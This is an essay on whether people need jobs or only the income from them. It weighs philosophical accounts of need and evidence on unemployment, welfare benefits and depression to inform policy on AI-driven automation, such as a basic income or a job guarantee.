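# Do people need jobs or incomes? The value of employment and what it means for automation policy

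## What a job provides and what the dispute is about

Most working-age adults get their money from a job, and many get other things from it too, such as colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning. Economists, psychologists and political philosophers have long debated whether people need the job itself or only the income. Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. If machines take over much of the work that employers now pay people to do, governments will have to decide how much to protect jobs and how much to rely on paying the people who lose them.

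In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, Kuttner (2026) describes asking a phone company what it would cost to make calls from London. The call-centre agent spent about half an hour on the question and could not complete the order. The company's AI answered the question and completed the order in about five minutes. Suppose the company replaces its agent with the AI but offers to pay her old salary, adjusted for inflation, for the rest of her life, and to keep paying for her health insurance and pension. Has she lost anything?

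She has lost very little financially, except perhaps a promotion. Her weekdays are free, and customers no longer shout at her about their bills. But she no longer sees the people on her shift, and if she was good at calming angry callers, nobody needs that skill now.

Work is any purposeful, effortful activity that produces something useful, whether paid or unpaid. A job, or employment, is work that someone does for pay under an arrangement with an employer or with customers, so a self-employed plumber has a job. Income is money from any source. The agent has lost her job and kept her income, but she can choose to keep working. If she spends her days nursing her father or answering phones for a charity, she may work as hard as she ever did.

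Her case also involves the three values at stake: income, identity and autonomy. Identity is how she and others see her, including the standing that comes with having an occupation. Autonomy is control over her own life, including the power to refuse a job and independence from whoever supplies her income. The offer increases her autonomy in one way and reduces it in another. She can now turn down any job she dislikes, which few call-centre agents can afford to do. But everything she lives on comes from one company that no longer needs her, whereas an agent who fell out with her old employer could at least take her skills to another.

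### The two positions

Kuttner retells a parable by the economist Wassily Leontief, in which production becomes so automated that only one worker remains, whose job is to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the benefit of all the wealth, and what everyone else would do for a living. The second question covers both how people would support themselves and what they would do, and sending them cheques would solve only the problem of support.

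On one view, policy has nothing more to settle, because people need money and jobs are only one way of delivering it. Standard economic theory leans in this direction. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, notes that it treats employment purely as a burden on the worker, something people would do less of if they could. Defenders of this view can accept that people also want company, routine and a sense of purpose, since families, clubs, study and voluntary work provide these too, and plenty of jobs provide them badly. On this view, the agent may need some time to adjust, but the payment gives her that time.

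The rival view is that employment provides things a payment cannot. A company that pays the agent to answer its phones shows that it wants her work, and it would show the opposite by paying her to stay at home. A job also brings people together and gives them fixed hours, which many would not have arranged for themselves. Economists call this the non-monetary value of a job, meaning everything good or bad about it for the worker apart from pay and material benefits, including the callers who shout. Jacobs found that a fifth of workers in four countries would not leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and concludes that a basic income may be necessary in a large AI shock but still fail to make up for what workers lose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people without jobs, reaches much the same conclusion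 about purely material help. Both papers come at least partly from Google DeepMind, which builds AI, though it is not obvious which way that interest would bias their conclusions.

The American public sides with the second view. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work, and 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, as Chan and colleagues report. Ramamurti published the results in December 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Younger people and non-voters liked the idea best, but even among them fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their own interests would be a good thing. Respondents also preferred a government promise of jobs to an income with no work attached.

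The 67% figure measures what people believe about jobs, and most of those who answered have never lived for years on a secure income without one. They may be wrong about how they would fare, and some may have been thinking of other people. The belief itself can also affect people without jobs. If two-thirds of the agent's neighbours think that dignity comes from a job, she will probably feel their opinion, and her loss of standing will be real even if nothing else about joblessness would have harmed her.

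Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people about jobs and cash again in March 2026, and *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) gives the wording. Asked how government should protect Americans from AI job losses, 54% chose creating jobs and 17% chose direct income support. But the jobs were described as "good-paying", while the cash was to let people "meet their basic needs", so someone who cared only about income would also have picked the job. The firm also tests how much political videos raise support for Democrats, so its questions may be closer to campaign messages than a neutral survey's would be. The result shows that a promise of good jobs is popular. To show that people prefer the job itself, a question would have to offer the same income with or without it.

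### Why the answer changes policy

Suppose the agent earns $36,000 a year and an AI system can handle the same calls for $6,000, so replacing her would save the company $30,000. If she valued the job only for its pay and found the hours a burden, she might be just as content at home on $25,000. The company could then pay her $28,000 a year and still be $2,000 better off, and she would be better off too. In that case, forbidding automation with compensation would make both of them worse off.

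Now suppose she valued the job for more than its pay, so that only $40,000 a year would leave her as content as before. No payment out of the $30,000 saving can make her whole. The switch still looks efficient in the company's accounts, because her loss does not appear there. And if part of what she lost is something money cannot buy at all, a bigger payment does not help either. (The lifelong salary in the original example would cost the company $6,000 a year more than keeping her on, which is one reason employers do not make such offers. An AI that also brought in more business would leave more to share.)

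Both sides can agree that displacement without compensation harms people. They disagree about what harm, if any, remains after compensation. If none remains, the sensible course is to let automation proceed, tax the gains and pay those who lose out. If some remains, there is a case for slowing automation or replacing lost jobs with other jobs, but it is not conclusive. The remaining harm has to be weighed against what automation gives everyone else, and the remedy might be neither cash nor a job. Chan and colleagues suggest volunteering and civic roles as other sources of what employment provides.

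Three policies recur in the argument. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. A wage subsidy is a public payment that raises what a worker earns or lowers what an employer pays for labour. A UBI would give the agent money whether or not she took another job, while a job guarantee would offer her a new one. A wage subsidy might have kept her in her old job, but on the figures above the government would have had to cover $30,000 of her $36,000 salary to make employing her as cheap as using the machine, and a subsidy that large would be very close to a job guarantee.

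### Life satisfaction and daily mood

Findings about job loss depend a good deal on how researchers measure well-being. Life satisfaction, which psychologists call evaluative well-being, is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Surveys measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Daily mood, or affective well-being, is what a person feels from hour to hour, such as contentment, boredom, anger or stress. One way to measure it is the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people go back over the previous day episode by episode and rate how they felt in each. Psychologists measure purpose in life, mental health and physical health separately.

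Life satisfaction and daily mood can diverge because they respond to different things. The agent judges her life against some standard of how it ought to be going, and that standard may well include having a job. Her mood on a Tuesday morning depends more on what she is doing at the time, and taking a walk is more pleasant than handling complaints. Research on unemployment shows roughly this pattern. Chan and colleagues report that people who lose their jobs involuntarily suffer a marked fall in life satisfaction, while their daily mood often holds steady.

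On the same data, joblessness looks much less damaging when judged by mood than by life satisfaction. A fall in life satisfaction might come from losing something valuable or from falling short of a standard that society could in time relax, so it does not settle the dispute in favour of jobs.

Nobody has yet lived in an economy that runs without human labour, so the evidence comes from people who already lack a job or could do without one. Chan and colleagues compare the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who live on a partner's income, and citizens of the Gulf states, where governments have long employed most of the national workforce. None of these groups matches the agent exactly. She has the secure income of a retiree, but like most of the unemployed she did not choose to stop working. Chan and colleagues find that people who leave work voluntarily fare much better than people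 who are pushed out. The same payment might therefore do her more good if the company let her decide whether and when to take it.

### Jobs lost to AI by late 2026

Few people are in her position yet. US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to official figures reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). That rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs on balance that month, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about a million over the year. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 692,510 announced layoffs from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).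 Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That figure relies on companies' own statements about their plans, and it equals about 2% of the 6.9 million Americans who were out of work in November. More worryingly, AI accounted for 28% of November's cuts, and many came from outside the technology industry.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to follow several million US workers to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment had grown by about 4% since November 2022. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in less-exposed occupations. The gap narrows when the researchers allow for education, and they do not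 claim that AI caused it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026 and found none. Both findings could be true, since a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a bar is not unemployed. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds that young people's prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT and similar tools existed. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find no link between AI exposure and US job flows up to early 2026, but warn that such data cannot distinguish slow adoption from no effect.

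Where researchers do see a change, it comes more from reduced hiring than from firing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap among young workers mainly to employers taking on fewer of them. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, similarly finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find a new job, not because they lose jobs faster. This makes compensation harder than the agent's case suggests, because somebody could go on paying her old salary, but a 23-year-old whom no call centre ever hired has no previous salary to continue.

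## What it would mean to need a job

A 23-year-old whom no call centre will hire may want a job badly, but that does not settle whether she needs one. A person needs something if going without it will harm them, whether or not they want it. Many adults want a second home but would come to no harm without one, and small children need vegetables even when they refuse them.

The distinction between needing a job and wanting one matters because people usually have a stronger claim to others' help with what they need. Saying that people need jobs is a stronger claim than saying they like having them, and surveys mostly measure how much people like their jobs. Some workers in Jacobs's survey would refuse to stay home for 120% of their salary. This shows how much they wanted to keep working, but nobody observed how they would have fared at home.

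"Need" also has more than one meaning. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) separates goal needs from welfare needs. A smoker has a goal need for a match, because he cannot light his cigarette without one. People have a welfare need for a toothbrush, a friend or the rent money, because without them their lives will fall below some minimum level. A graduate who wants a mortgage may have a goal need for a job if banks lend only to people with salaries, but that need matters only as much as the mortgage does. The dispute about whether people need jobs is over welfare needs.

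Most philosophers define basic needs by what a person requires to avoid harm, but ordinary speakers use the term more loosely. *Broad, subjective, relative*, a study of how lay people use the phrase "basic need", found that participants were more willing to apply it to what a person requires to flourish than to what a person requires to avoid serious harm. They also denied that basic needs must be the same for everyone. So some of the Americans who told Blue Rose Research that people need jobs may have meant only that a good life usually includes one.

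### Harm across the realistic alternatives

The philosopher David Wiggins gave the best-known precise account of need in his essay "Claims of Need" (1987). As Colton sets it out, we start with the world as it is now and consider how things could go from here. We then rule out futures that are economically, technologically or politically unrealistic, and those that involve unacceptable acts. A person needs something if they have it in every remaining future in which they come to no harm, and if there is at least one such future. A man without shoes needs money to buy some, even though he could steal a pair, because stealing is unacceptable.

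On this account, the call-centre agent needs her job if she has no realistic way to avoid harm without a job. A lifelong payment from the phone company would be a realistic way if the company might actually offer it. Few employers would, so most people in her position need a job or public support. People's needs therefore depend partly on what governments and companies are prepared to do.

Wiggins also graded needs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. He asked how bad the harm of going without would be, how soon it would come, how far the need could be modified, and whether something else could serve instead. He reserved the strongest moral claim for vital needs, where the harm is grave, the need is hard to change and there is almost no substitute. Losing one's livelihood is plainly bad, so the argument about jobs is mostly about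 whether something else could take their place.

Colton thinks Wiggins's test leaves out too many particular needs. If you were stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, warm clothes would save you, and so would a campfire or a dune buggy. Since you could survive without any one of them if you had another, Wiggins's test implies that you need none of the three, only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". Colton proposes instead that a person needs something if having it would make life less unsatisfactory for a time, and better on the whole, than not having it.

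The two accounts can differ on whether someone needs a job. Suppose an unemployed man would be fine with either a job or a decent allowance, and his country's parliament could grant the allowance but won't. On Wiggins's account, he needs one or the other, but neither in particular. On Colton's, he needs a job, because without one he will be poor. Colton's account suits the man, who has to decide whether to apply for jobs. Wiggins's suits the parliament, which is choosing among the alternatives and cannot treat its own refusal to pay as fixed.

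Because Colton says "better on the whole", long-term effects count too. Nobody needs to skip a painful dental appointment that will prevent worse pain later. Likewise, suppose the agent was miserable for her first six months at home, then happier for the next thirty years than she would have been at the call centre. She did not need the job, even though losing it hurt her. A study that follows people for only a few months after they lose a job cannot rule out that they will be better off on the whole without it.

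### What a person cannot help caring about

In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Harry Frankfurt asked why needs should take precedence over desires. He took it for granted, as the philosopher Szabat notes, that people should and do rank needs above desires. To explain this ranking, he distinguished three kinds of need, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Free volitional needs are for things necessary only to satisfy a desire that a person could give up. Constrained volitional needs are for things necessary to satisfy a desire that a person cannot get rid of. Non-volitional needs, such as a sick person's need for medicine, do not depend on desire.

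Frankfurt argued that going without something harms a person only if they cannot give up the desire for it, or if no desire is involved. A collector who could lose interest in stamps can avoid frustration that way. An addict cannot choose to stop craving the drug, and an infection harms a person whatever they want. On this view, needs take precedence over wants because the person cannot avoid the harm by deciding to want something else.

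Some constrained desires are unlike addiction. Frankfurt thought that people often cannot help caring about a child or a vocation, and that they usually experience this as their own will rather than as something that overpowers it. A carpenter may be unable to stop caring about making furniture. If so, keeping him from it harms him, even though another man would happily take up golf instead.

This gives people who value employment a good argument, but it is hard to apply. Someone who sincerely says she could not live without her job may find after a year without it that she can. And even if a desire is inescapable, satisfying it may not be the best remedy. Most people would rather help an addict lose the craving than supply the drug. The right choice is much less obvious when the desire is to work.

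The 23-year-old poses another problem for Frankfurt. As Colton points out, he tied harm to becoming worse off than before. She has no job to lose. But he also allowed that someone in a stable bad condition suffers harm for lack of a cure, because the bad days add up. By the same reasoning, if being without a job is bad for her, each further year without one harms her.

### Needs and satisfiers

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to list what everyone needs. They began with physical health and autonomy, by which they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose. (Elsewhere in the argument about jobs, autonomy has the broader sense of control over one's own life.) Under these they listed more specific needs, such as food, housing, health care, education, close relationships and economic security. The list includes a safe working environment but not a job.

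The omission makes sense given that theorists of need distinguish a need from its satisfier, which is a particular means of meeting the need that another means might replace. Everybody needs some recreation, but one person gets it from music and another has to walk in the mountains. Jobs and pensions are both satisfiers of the need for economic security.

In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal explains that he and Gough wanted a universal standard partly because some cultures seriously harm vulnerable members in the name of cultural purity. Without such a standard, a critic has no grounds for objecting. By the same reasoning, most people in a country that prizes employment can believe that everybody needs a job and still be wrong.

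Soper, reviewing the book *A Theory of Human Need*, objects that it is easy to agree on abstract needs. Few people deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but people object when a theorist says exactly what would meet that need. A theory abstract enough to avoid this objection is of little use in making policy. The argument about jobs fits this pattern, since both sides accept the need for economic security but disagree about what can provide it.

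A list of needs can also assume an answer to whether people need jobs. The philosopher David Braybrooke counted something as a basic need if a person could not carry out the four social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. Including the role of worker builds the importance of employment into the test.

### Three claims in one sentence

The political theorist Brian Barry held that every statement of need is incomplete until someone says what the needed thing is for, and that only the purpose matters. Wiggins disagreed, because avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. Nobody has to explain why a baby needs a clean nappy. Asking what a job is for still helps, though, because people who say "people need jobs" would give at least three different answers.

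One answer, the income claim, is that people need an income and most can realistically get one only through a job. Nobody disputes the first part. A lasting alternative source of income would show the second to be false, provided it paid enough, people could rely on it, and the country could afford it. Retirement pensions already provide such an income for one age group. A one-year payment would not be a fair test, because recipients would still need a job when it ended.

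Another answer, the by-products claim, is that people need other goods, such as company, routine or respect, which jobs happen to supply. Evidence against this claim could show that one of these goods is not a need, because people with a secure income come to no harm without it, or that jobs do not supply it, because people with jobs have no more of it than similar people without jobs. Chan and colleagues reach a conclusion of the second kind about company, finding that unemployed people see less of others mainly because they have lost money and standing, not because they have lost the workplace as somewhere to meet.

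Finally, some people mean that nothing can replace a job. Lewis (2018), in *Beyond the work-centred society*, quotes the British politician Chuka Umunna, who said that losing work robs people of life's "meaning and purpose". According to this employment claim, a person with plenty of money, friends, routine and respect would still suffer without a job. The claim would be false if people who had all of these but no job did well over many years.

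If volunteering in a hospice does for people what a job does, the employment claim is false, but the by-products claim can still be true. An LSE blog post argues that economists miss "the needs of humans as producers", who have creative capacities to exercise. The post may well be right, but people can exercise those capacities in an allotment or an amateur orchestra, so its argument supports a need for work and gives little reason to think they need jobs.

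The employment claim is hard to test fairly. If jobless people do badly, a sceptic can say that they lacked some by-product of employment that nobody measured, and if they do well, a believer can say that their voluntary work was effectively a job. Researchers can limit this by naming the by-products before they look at the results. Believers can also strengthen their case by pointing to something that only employment can provide. The best candidate is earning one's own living, which no gift or public payment can replace. They would still have to show that never earning a living harms a person, rather than only depriving them of something good.

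Workers value their jobs for different reasons. In the survey by Jacobs, 26% valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for belonging and the chance to socialise, and 17% for recognition and prestige. These answers do not show who would be harmed by not having a job, because someone can enjoy office life and still get on well without it.

### An heir, a surgeon and a despised man

Suppose an heir has never had a job and is content. If his life is going as well as it seems, the claim that everybody needs a job is false. A defender of the claim might reply that he is missing something without knowing it. That is possible, since people can need things they have never thought of, but the defender then has to identify a harm other than the lack of a job itself.

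A better reply is that people need jobs because going without one is risky. Colton points out that people need seat belts even though most journeys end safely, and that a person needs to keep away from a bomb with a 70% chance of going off, even though he might walk past it unhurt. If most people without jobs eventually came to harm, the heir might just be lucky. One contented heir cannot refute this version of the claim, because testing it takes evidence about groups.

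The heir also has advantages besides money. People tend to respect inherited wealth, he grew up expecting not to have a job, and his friends may be free on weekdays too. He shows that a person with all these advantages can do without a job. The call-centre agent would have the money but perhaps none of the other advantages.

Suppose a surgeon would operate unpaid and has savings, so the income claim does not apply to her. She cares about operating, which is work, and a charity hospital that paid her nothing might suit her as well as her present employer. She would still need colleagues, equipment, a licence and patients. An organisation has to provide these, and in practice it is usually an employer, so for her the difference between work and a job may be small.

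On Frankfurt's account, the surgeon needs to operate if she could not come to care about something else, and only wants to if she could. Suppose a machine could do the operation more safely. If she cares about patients recovering, she should be glad to let it operate, though she may be at a loss afterwards. If she cares about operating for its own sake, letting her continue would put patients at greater risk, and their need for the safer operation is stronger than her need to perform it.

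The third case is a man who is miserable without a job only because his neighbours despise the jobless. By Wiggins's test, he needs a job if he can neither move away nor change his neighbours' minds, because he then has a job in every realistic future in which he avoids harm. The test takes existing social norms into account, even if the neighbours ought to behave better.

His case nevertheless supports the by-products claim. He needs respect, and in his town only a job brings it. If the town respected fathers at home or lifeboat volunteers as much as workers, he could do without a job. He could therefore be helped either by finding him a job or by changing what people in the town think of the jobless. How many real people resemble him depends on how strong the norm to work is, that is, the expectation that adults who can work should have a job.

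### Is the desire for work an adaptive preference?

The despised man knows why he wants a job. Other people may have absorbed their neighbours' view so completely that they cannot imagine wanting anything else. The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks this describes most people. His paper *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018) argues that governments facing a shortage of jobs should give the desire for work less weight than other desires. By "work" he mostly means paid employment.

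Cholbi's argument starts from a general account of adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the idea with the fable of a fox that fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is right to stop jumping, just as someone whose favourite coffee shop has closed is right to stop planning to go there. Its mistake is to think worse of the grapes without any evidence about how they taste. Cholbi's example is a sexist society that bars women from higher education, where many women come not to want it. A policymaker who took their indifference at face value would perpetuate the injustice.

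In Cholbi's account, such preferences have three features. They form under unjust conditions. The people who hold them come to see the alternatives as unthinkable, or at least "not for them". And their overall judgement of what they prefer is more favourable than their judgements of its details would support, which suggests that it rests on something other than evidence. Cholbi argues that the desire for work has all three features.

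Cholbi argues that jobs are often unjust because they give workers a poor return on their effort and employers take liberties that workers would not accept from a government. Three-fifths of people in poverty in Britain lived in a household where someone had a job. American commuters spent about 180 hours a year travelling. Employers test workers for drugs, watch them electronically and police what they talk about. Workers cannot easily refuse these terms, since nearly everyone has to work to live decently. But Cholbi accepts that many well-paid, skilled or unionised workers get a fair deal, and injustice does not easily explain their desire for work. The injustice might also be a reason to improve jobs, since a person who wants a job may reasonably want a better one than is on offer.

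Cholbi argues that people find the alternatives to a job unthinkable, pointing to welfare systems that pay only people who have or seek a job, and to a culture that treats hard work as the mark of a good citizen. He says people know in the abstract that one could live without a job, but that it is a real option for very few. This is the weakest step in the argument. Most people know retirees, students and stay-at-home parents, and many have been one themselves. Cholbi himself mentions that lottery winners and retirees often keep working when they hardly need the money, so they turn down an alternative that is open to them. He could answer that they grew up with the same norm as everyone else and that having money does not remove it. That may be so, but then we can't tell from the fact that people keep working whether they do so out of ingrained habit or well-informed choice.

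His evidence that people rate their work more highly overall than they rate its details comes from surveys. In a 2008 American survey by Jenkins and colleagues, fewer than half of workers were very satisfied with any of six aspects of their jobs, yet 51% were satisfied with the job as a whole. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because "very satisfied" is a higher bar than "satisfied". The six aspects were also limited to hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income, which leaves out colleagues, status and the feeling of being useful. Someone who values a job for those reasons could be lukewarm about all six aspects and still judge the job as a whole correctly.

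Cholbi also cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which about two-thirds of American workers often worked at high speed or to tight deadlines, while four in five found their jobs meaningful in some way. But a job can be both tiring and meaningful, as raising children is. People can also dislike the job they have and still be right to want one, just as a tenant can complain about the damp, the rent and the landlord and still be right to want somewhere to live.

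Even if Cholbi is right about where the desire for a job comes from, frustrating it could still be harmful. Under Wiggins's test, whether people need jobs depends on what will happen to them if they go without, and the origin of their desire does not change that. Many of the attachments people would suffer most from losing, such as to a language or a religion, also come from upbringing. A woman who has spent thirty years learning to measure herself by her job will suffer when she loses it, even if a fairer society would have taught her something else. Cholbi largely concedes this. He expects widespread distress, guilt and loss of identity if jobs disappear, and calls for a "soft landing" in which people get used to work mattering less.

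His two cases also differ. The usual lesson about women barred from university is that the state should open universities to them, and any woman who still does not want to go can stay away. Discounting the desire for work could mean letting people lose an option they want to keep, which is harder to justify. Most of the reforms he recommends avoid this problem. Even if his diagnosis is wrong, a shorter working week, earlier retirement and benefits without work conditions would all let people try a life with less work and find out whether they like it.

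Worries about adaptive preferences apply equally to people who are content without jobs. An heir who has never had a job may think poorly of employment because they have never experienced it, and long-term unemployed people may say they no longer want a job because they have given up hope of finding one. A researcher who dismisses workers' enthusiasm for their jobs as conditioning should not take the contentment of jobless people at face value.

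### Why wants count as well

Even if nobody needed a job, it would matter that many people want one. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment or an extension to their library. Exercise is arguably a need, because it is good for their health, while the extension is only something they want. They would still prefer the extension, and it would be odd for an official to insist on the equipment. Giving people what they want usually makes their lives better by their own standards, and it respects their right to decide how to live.

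Wants can also determine an economic decision. The agent could lose more by leaving than the company would save, whether she needs the job or is simply fond of it. A government that counted only needs could therefore approve changes that cause people to lose more than they gain.

But a calculation based only on what people would accept to give up work can understate the harm to poorer people. A lawyer might want $400,000 to give up a career, while a cleaner with debts would take $25,000, even if the cleaner would end up lonely and ill and the lawyer would be fine. The cleaner accepts less because each dollar matters more to someone with little money. Looking at harm directly corrects for this, which is one good reason to keep the idea of need. People can also misjudge how they will feel. What they want is evidence about what will make their lives go well, and it deserves more weight when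 they have tried the alternative.

### Needs that depend on social arrangements

The political theorist David Miller has an account of need that fits the despised man well. Miller holds that people are harmed when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their society, and that what such a life requires varies from place to place. People need food everywhere, but they need to be able to read only in societies that rely on writing. Miller calls needs like literacy societal needs, and argues that they are just as objective as the universal ones and have just as much moral force. An adult who cannot read is badly off in a modern city, even though a herder who could not read a thousand years ago was not.

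A job may be a need of this kind. If so, joblessness does real harm wherever people treat employment as the price of respect, and the harm would shrink if they stopped. But even if governments tried to change that attitude, people could not do without jobs until an alternative worked in the society they live in. Most people still needed to read after audiobooks appeared, for example, because forms, road signs and employers required it.

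On Wiggins's test, whether someone needs a job depends partly on the time scale. A man of 40 cannot change his town's opinion of the jobless by next spring, so an alternative that depends on that change is not realistic for him. A national government might change such attitudes over a generation, through shorter working weeks or greater recognition for carers. He can therefore need a job this year even if his grandchildren will not. Policy also affects how long the need lasts. A government that makes a point of finding everyone a job tells people that having one is what counts, but if it stops too early, those left without jobs will live among neighbours who still look down on them. A worker who is 55 when her call centre closes may never see attitudes change, so she has a stronger claim to another job, or to some other respected role, than a child who will grow up after they have changed.

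## Income: how much money would replace a job

Some people would say that a 55-year-old whose call centre closes doesn't need another job or a respected role, as long as someone keeps paying her. They argue that jobs matter to people because of the pay, and that a government can provide the pay in another way, so people who lose their jobs need not be harmed.

Alex Howlett, a supporter of basic income, argues that "people need money, not jobs." Howlett thinks a job should exist only when there is work that needs doing, and a wage should serve only to get somebody to do it. Instead, Howlett says, governments create and protect jobs as an excuse to pay people. They put tariffs on cheap Chinese steel so that Americans will keep making steel, and central banks keep failing companies open with cheap credit. These jobs take up time that workers could have spent as they chose. Howlett concludes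 that a job is worth having only if its product is worth more than the time it takes.

That comparison leaves out what the worker gets from the job besides pay. Suppose a man's work in a struggling steel mill is worth $20,000 a year to customers, and he values the free time he gives up at $21,000. Howlett would close the mill. But if the man also gets $5,000 worth of companionship and pride from working there, closing it destroys more than it saves. Howlett could reply that the man might find these elsewhere, perhaps in a rowing club, in which case $5,000 is too high. That may be true, but it needs evidence about what mills and rowing clubs do for people.

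Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, makes a more modest case, mostly about the second step. He expects AI to put some people out of work, at least for a time, but notes that Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. He argues that generous unemployment benefits can make this fairly painless if child care, education and health care don't depend on having a job either. His editor, John Thomason, adds in an introduction that most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, elderly or looking after someone.

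Thomason's point shows that a country can support many people who earn nothing. It is less relevant to the call-centre agent, because young children aren't expected to have jobs and don't miss having them. Most of Bruenig's 60 million moves must also involve only a short time out of work or lead out of the labour force, since only 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026. Supporting someone for two months between jobs is much cheaper than supporting her until she retires. Still, pensions show that governments can pay people for decades, so the more doubtful claim is that pay is all that matters.

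### How much of the harm is financial

If losing a job hurts people only because they lose its pay, it should hurt less where they lose less money, and it does seem to. Carlos Riumallo-Herl and colleagues followed workers aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries from 2006 to 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. Depression scores rose by 28.2% in the United States and by 7.5% in Europe among workers who lost their jobs because their firm closed unexpectedly. Chan and colleagues cite this almost fourfold difference as evidence that safety nets work.

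Closures are a fairer test than other job losses because a firm that shuts dismisses everybody, while a manager choosing whom to lay off may pick someone who is already struggling. But when the researchers counted all job losses, the rises were only 4.8% in the United States and 3.4% in Europe. The American figure for closures is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 9% to 48%. The difference between the continents is probably real, but "four times" is only a rough estimate.

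Riumallo-Herl's explanation, in *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs*, is that European benefits were generous enough for people to get by without drawing on their savings. Consistent with this, *Wealth and depression*, a research review, reports that among Americans who lost their jobs, those who had little or no wealth beforehand became significantly more depressed than those who had some, while in Europe wealth made no clear difference. It also covers a study by Gallo and colleagues, which found that people with below-average savings were still more depressed four and six years after losing a job than people who had kept theirs. Among people with above-average savings, there was no significant difference. However, one American study found that wealth mattered for white people but not for black people, and another found no relation at all.

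At face value, the closure figures suggest that European levels of support would prevent about three-quarters of the American rise in depression. That is a rough guess, because the United States and Europe differ in other ways, including their attitudes to work. Lost income may also explain part of the remaining quarter, since most unemployed Europeans lose some income too.

Belgian evidence supports the income-only argument more directly. Lorant and colleagues followed 11,909 adults through most of the 1990s to see which changes in their lives coincided with depression. Becoming poor or coming under greater financial strain was associated with more depression, but becoming unemployed was not. A rise in income was not associated with less depression, which may mean that staying out of poverty matters more than regaining one's old salary. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a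 systematic review that includes the Belgian study, also lists a study by Salm that found no effect of business closures on depression among older Americans between 1994 and 2002. This finding fits neither side's argument well, since those workers had lost a wage as well as a job. Perhaps they found it easier to get new jobs than people did after 2008.

Research on suicide also suggests that benefits help. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports a study by Cylus and colleagues of American states from 1968 to 2008, which found that suicide rates rose with unemployment, but less steeply where unemployment benefits were more generous. According to *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors*, reviewers who searched for studies up to October 2018 found only six on unemployment policy and suicide, all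 comparing whole states or countries. More support was generally associated with fewer suicides, but such studies cannot show whether the people who died were unemployed.

Chan and colleagues add that generous benefits reduce the harm unemployment does to people's own ratings of their health. The evidence that benefits prevent diagnosed illness is weaker. *The Health Effects of US Unemployment Insurance Policy* matched 16,108 Americans in their fifties and sixties with the benefits their states paid. Benefits that were 1% higher were associated with 18% lower odds of heart disease, an implausibly large difference, and the association disappeared when the researchers compared each state only with itself over time. The generous states were probably healthier for other reasons.

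Good benefits do not prevent all the harm, either. Denmark has a strong welfare state, yet Chan and colleagues report that Danes who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79% higher death rate in the year of the job loss and an 11% higher rate 20 years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the 79% figure is a large increase in a small risk. Suicide, traffic accidents and illness caused by alcohol became more common. Someone who believes that only income matters could answer that Danish benefits replace only part of a wage for a limited time, so these workers also had financial troubles.

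That answer is fair, and it applies to nearly all this research. Lost income clearly accounts for much of the harm, as argued by the psychologist David Fryer, whose theory of unemployment centres on financial strain. But hardly anyone in these studies lost a job and kept a full salary, so the studies don't show how such a person would fare. Jacobs instead asked people with jobs how much money they would want in exchange for giving them up.

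### A formula for replacement income

A worker's replacement income is the yearly payment at which she would be equally content to keep her job or give it up. Jacobs derives a formula for it by assuming that her satisfaction has two parts, one from money and one from everything else.

Call her yearly wage M, and let *a* stand for what one extra dollar is worth to her. Her pay then contributes *a* × M to her satisfaction. Call the non-monetary value of her job J. If she leaves, she gets a yearly payment T in place of the wage, and with it the non-monetary value of life without the job, F, which covers her free time and whatever she does with it. (Jacobs uses different letters, and divides J and F into purpose, community and status.) She is equally content either way when

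*a* × M + J = *a* × T + F

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by *a* gives her replacement income:

T = M + (J − F) / *a*

The payment has to equal her wage plus the dollar value of how much better the job is than life without it, leaving the money aside. If life without the job is better, that value is negative and she will accept less than her wage. The income-only argument in effect assumes that J is never greater than F, so a payment equal to the wage always makes up for the job.

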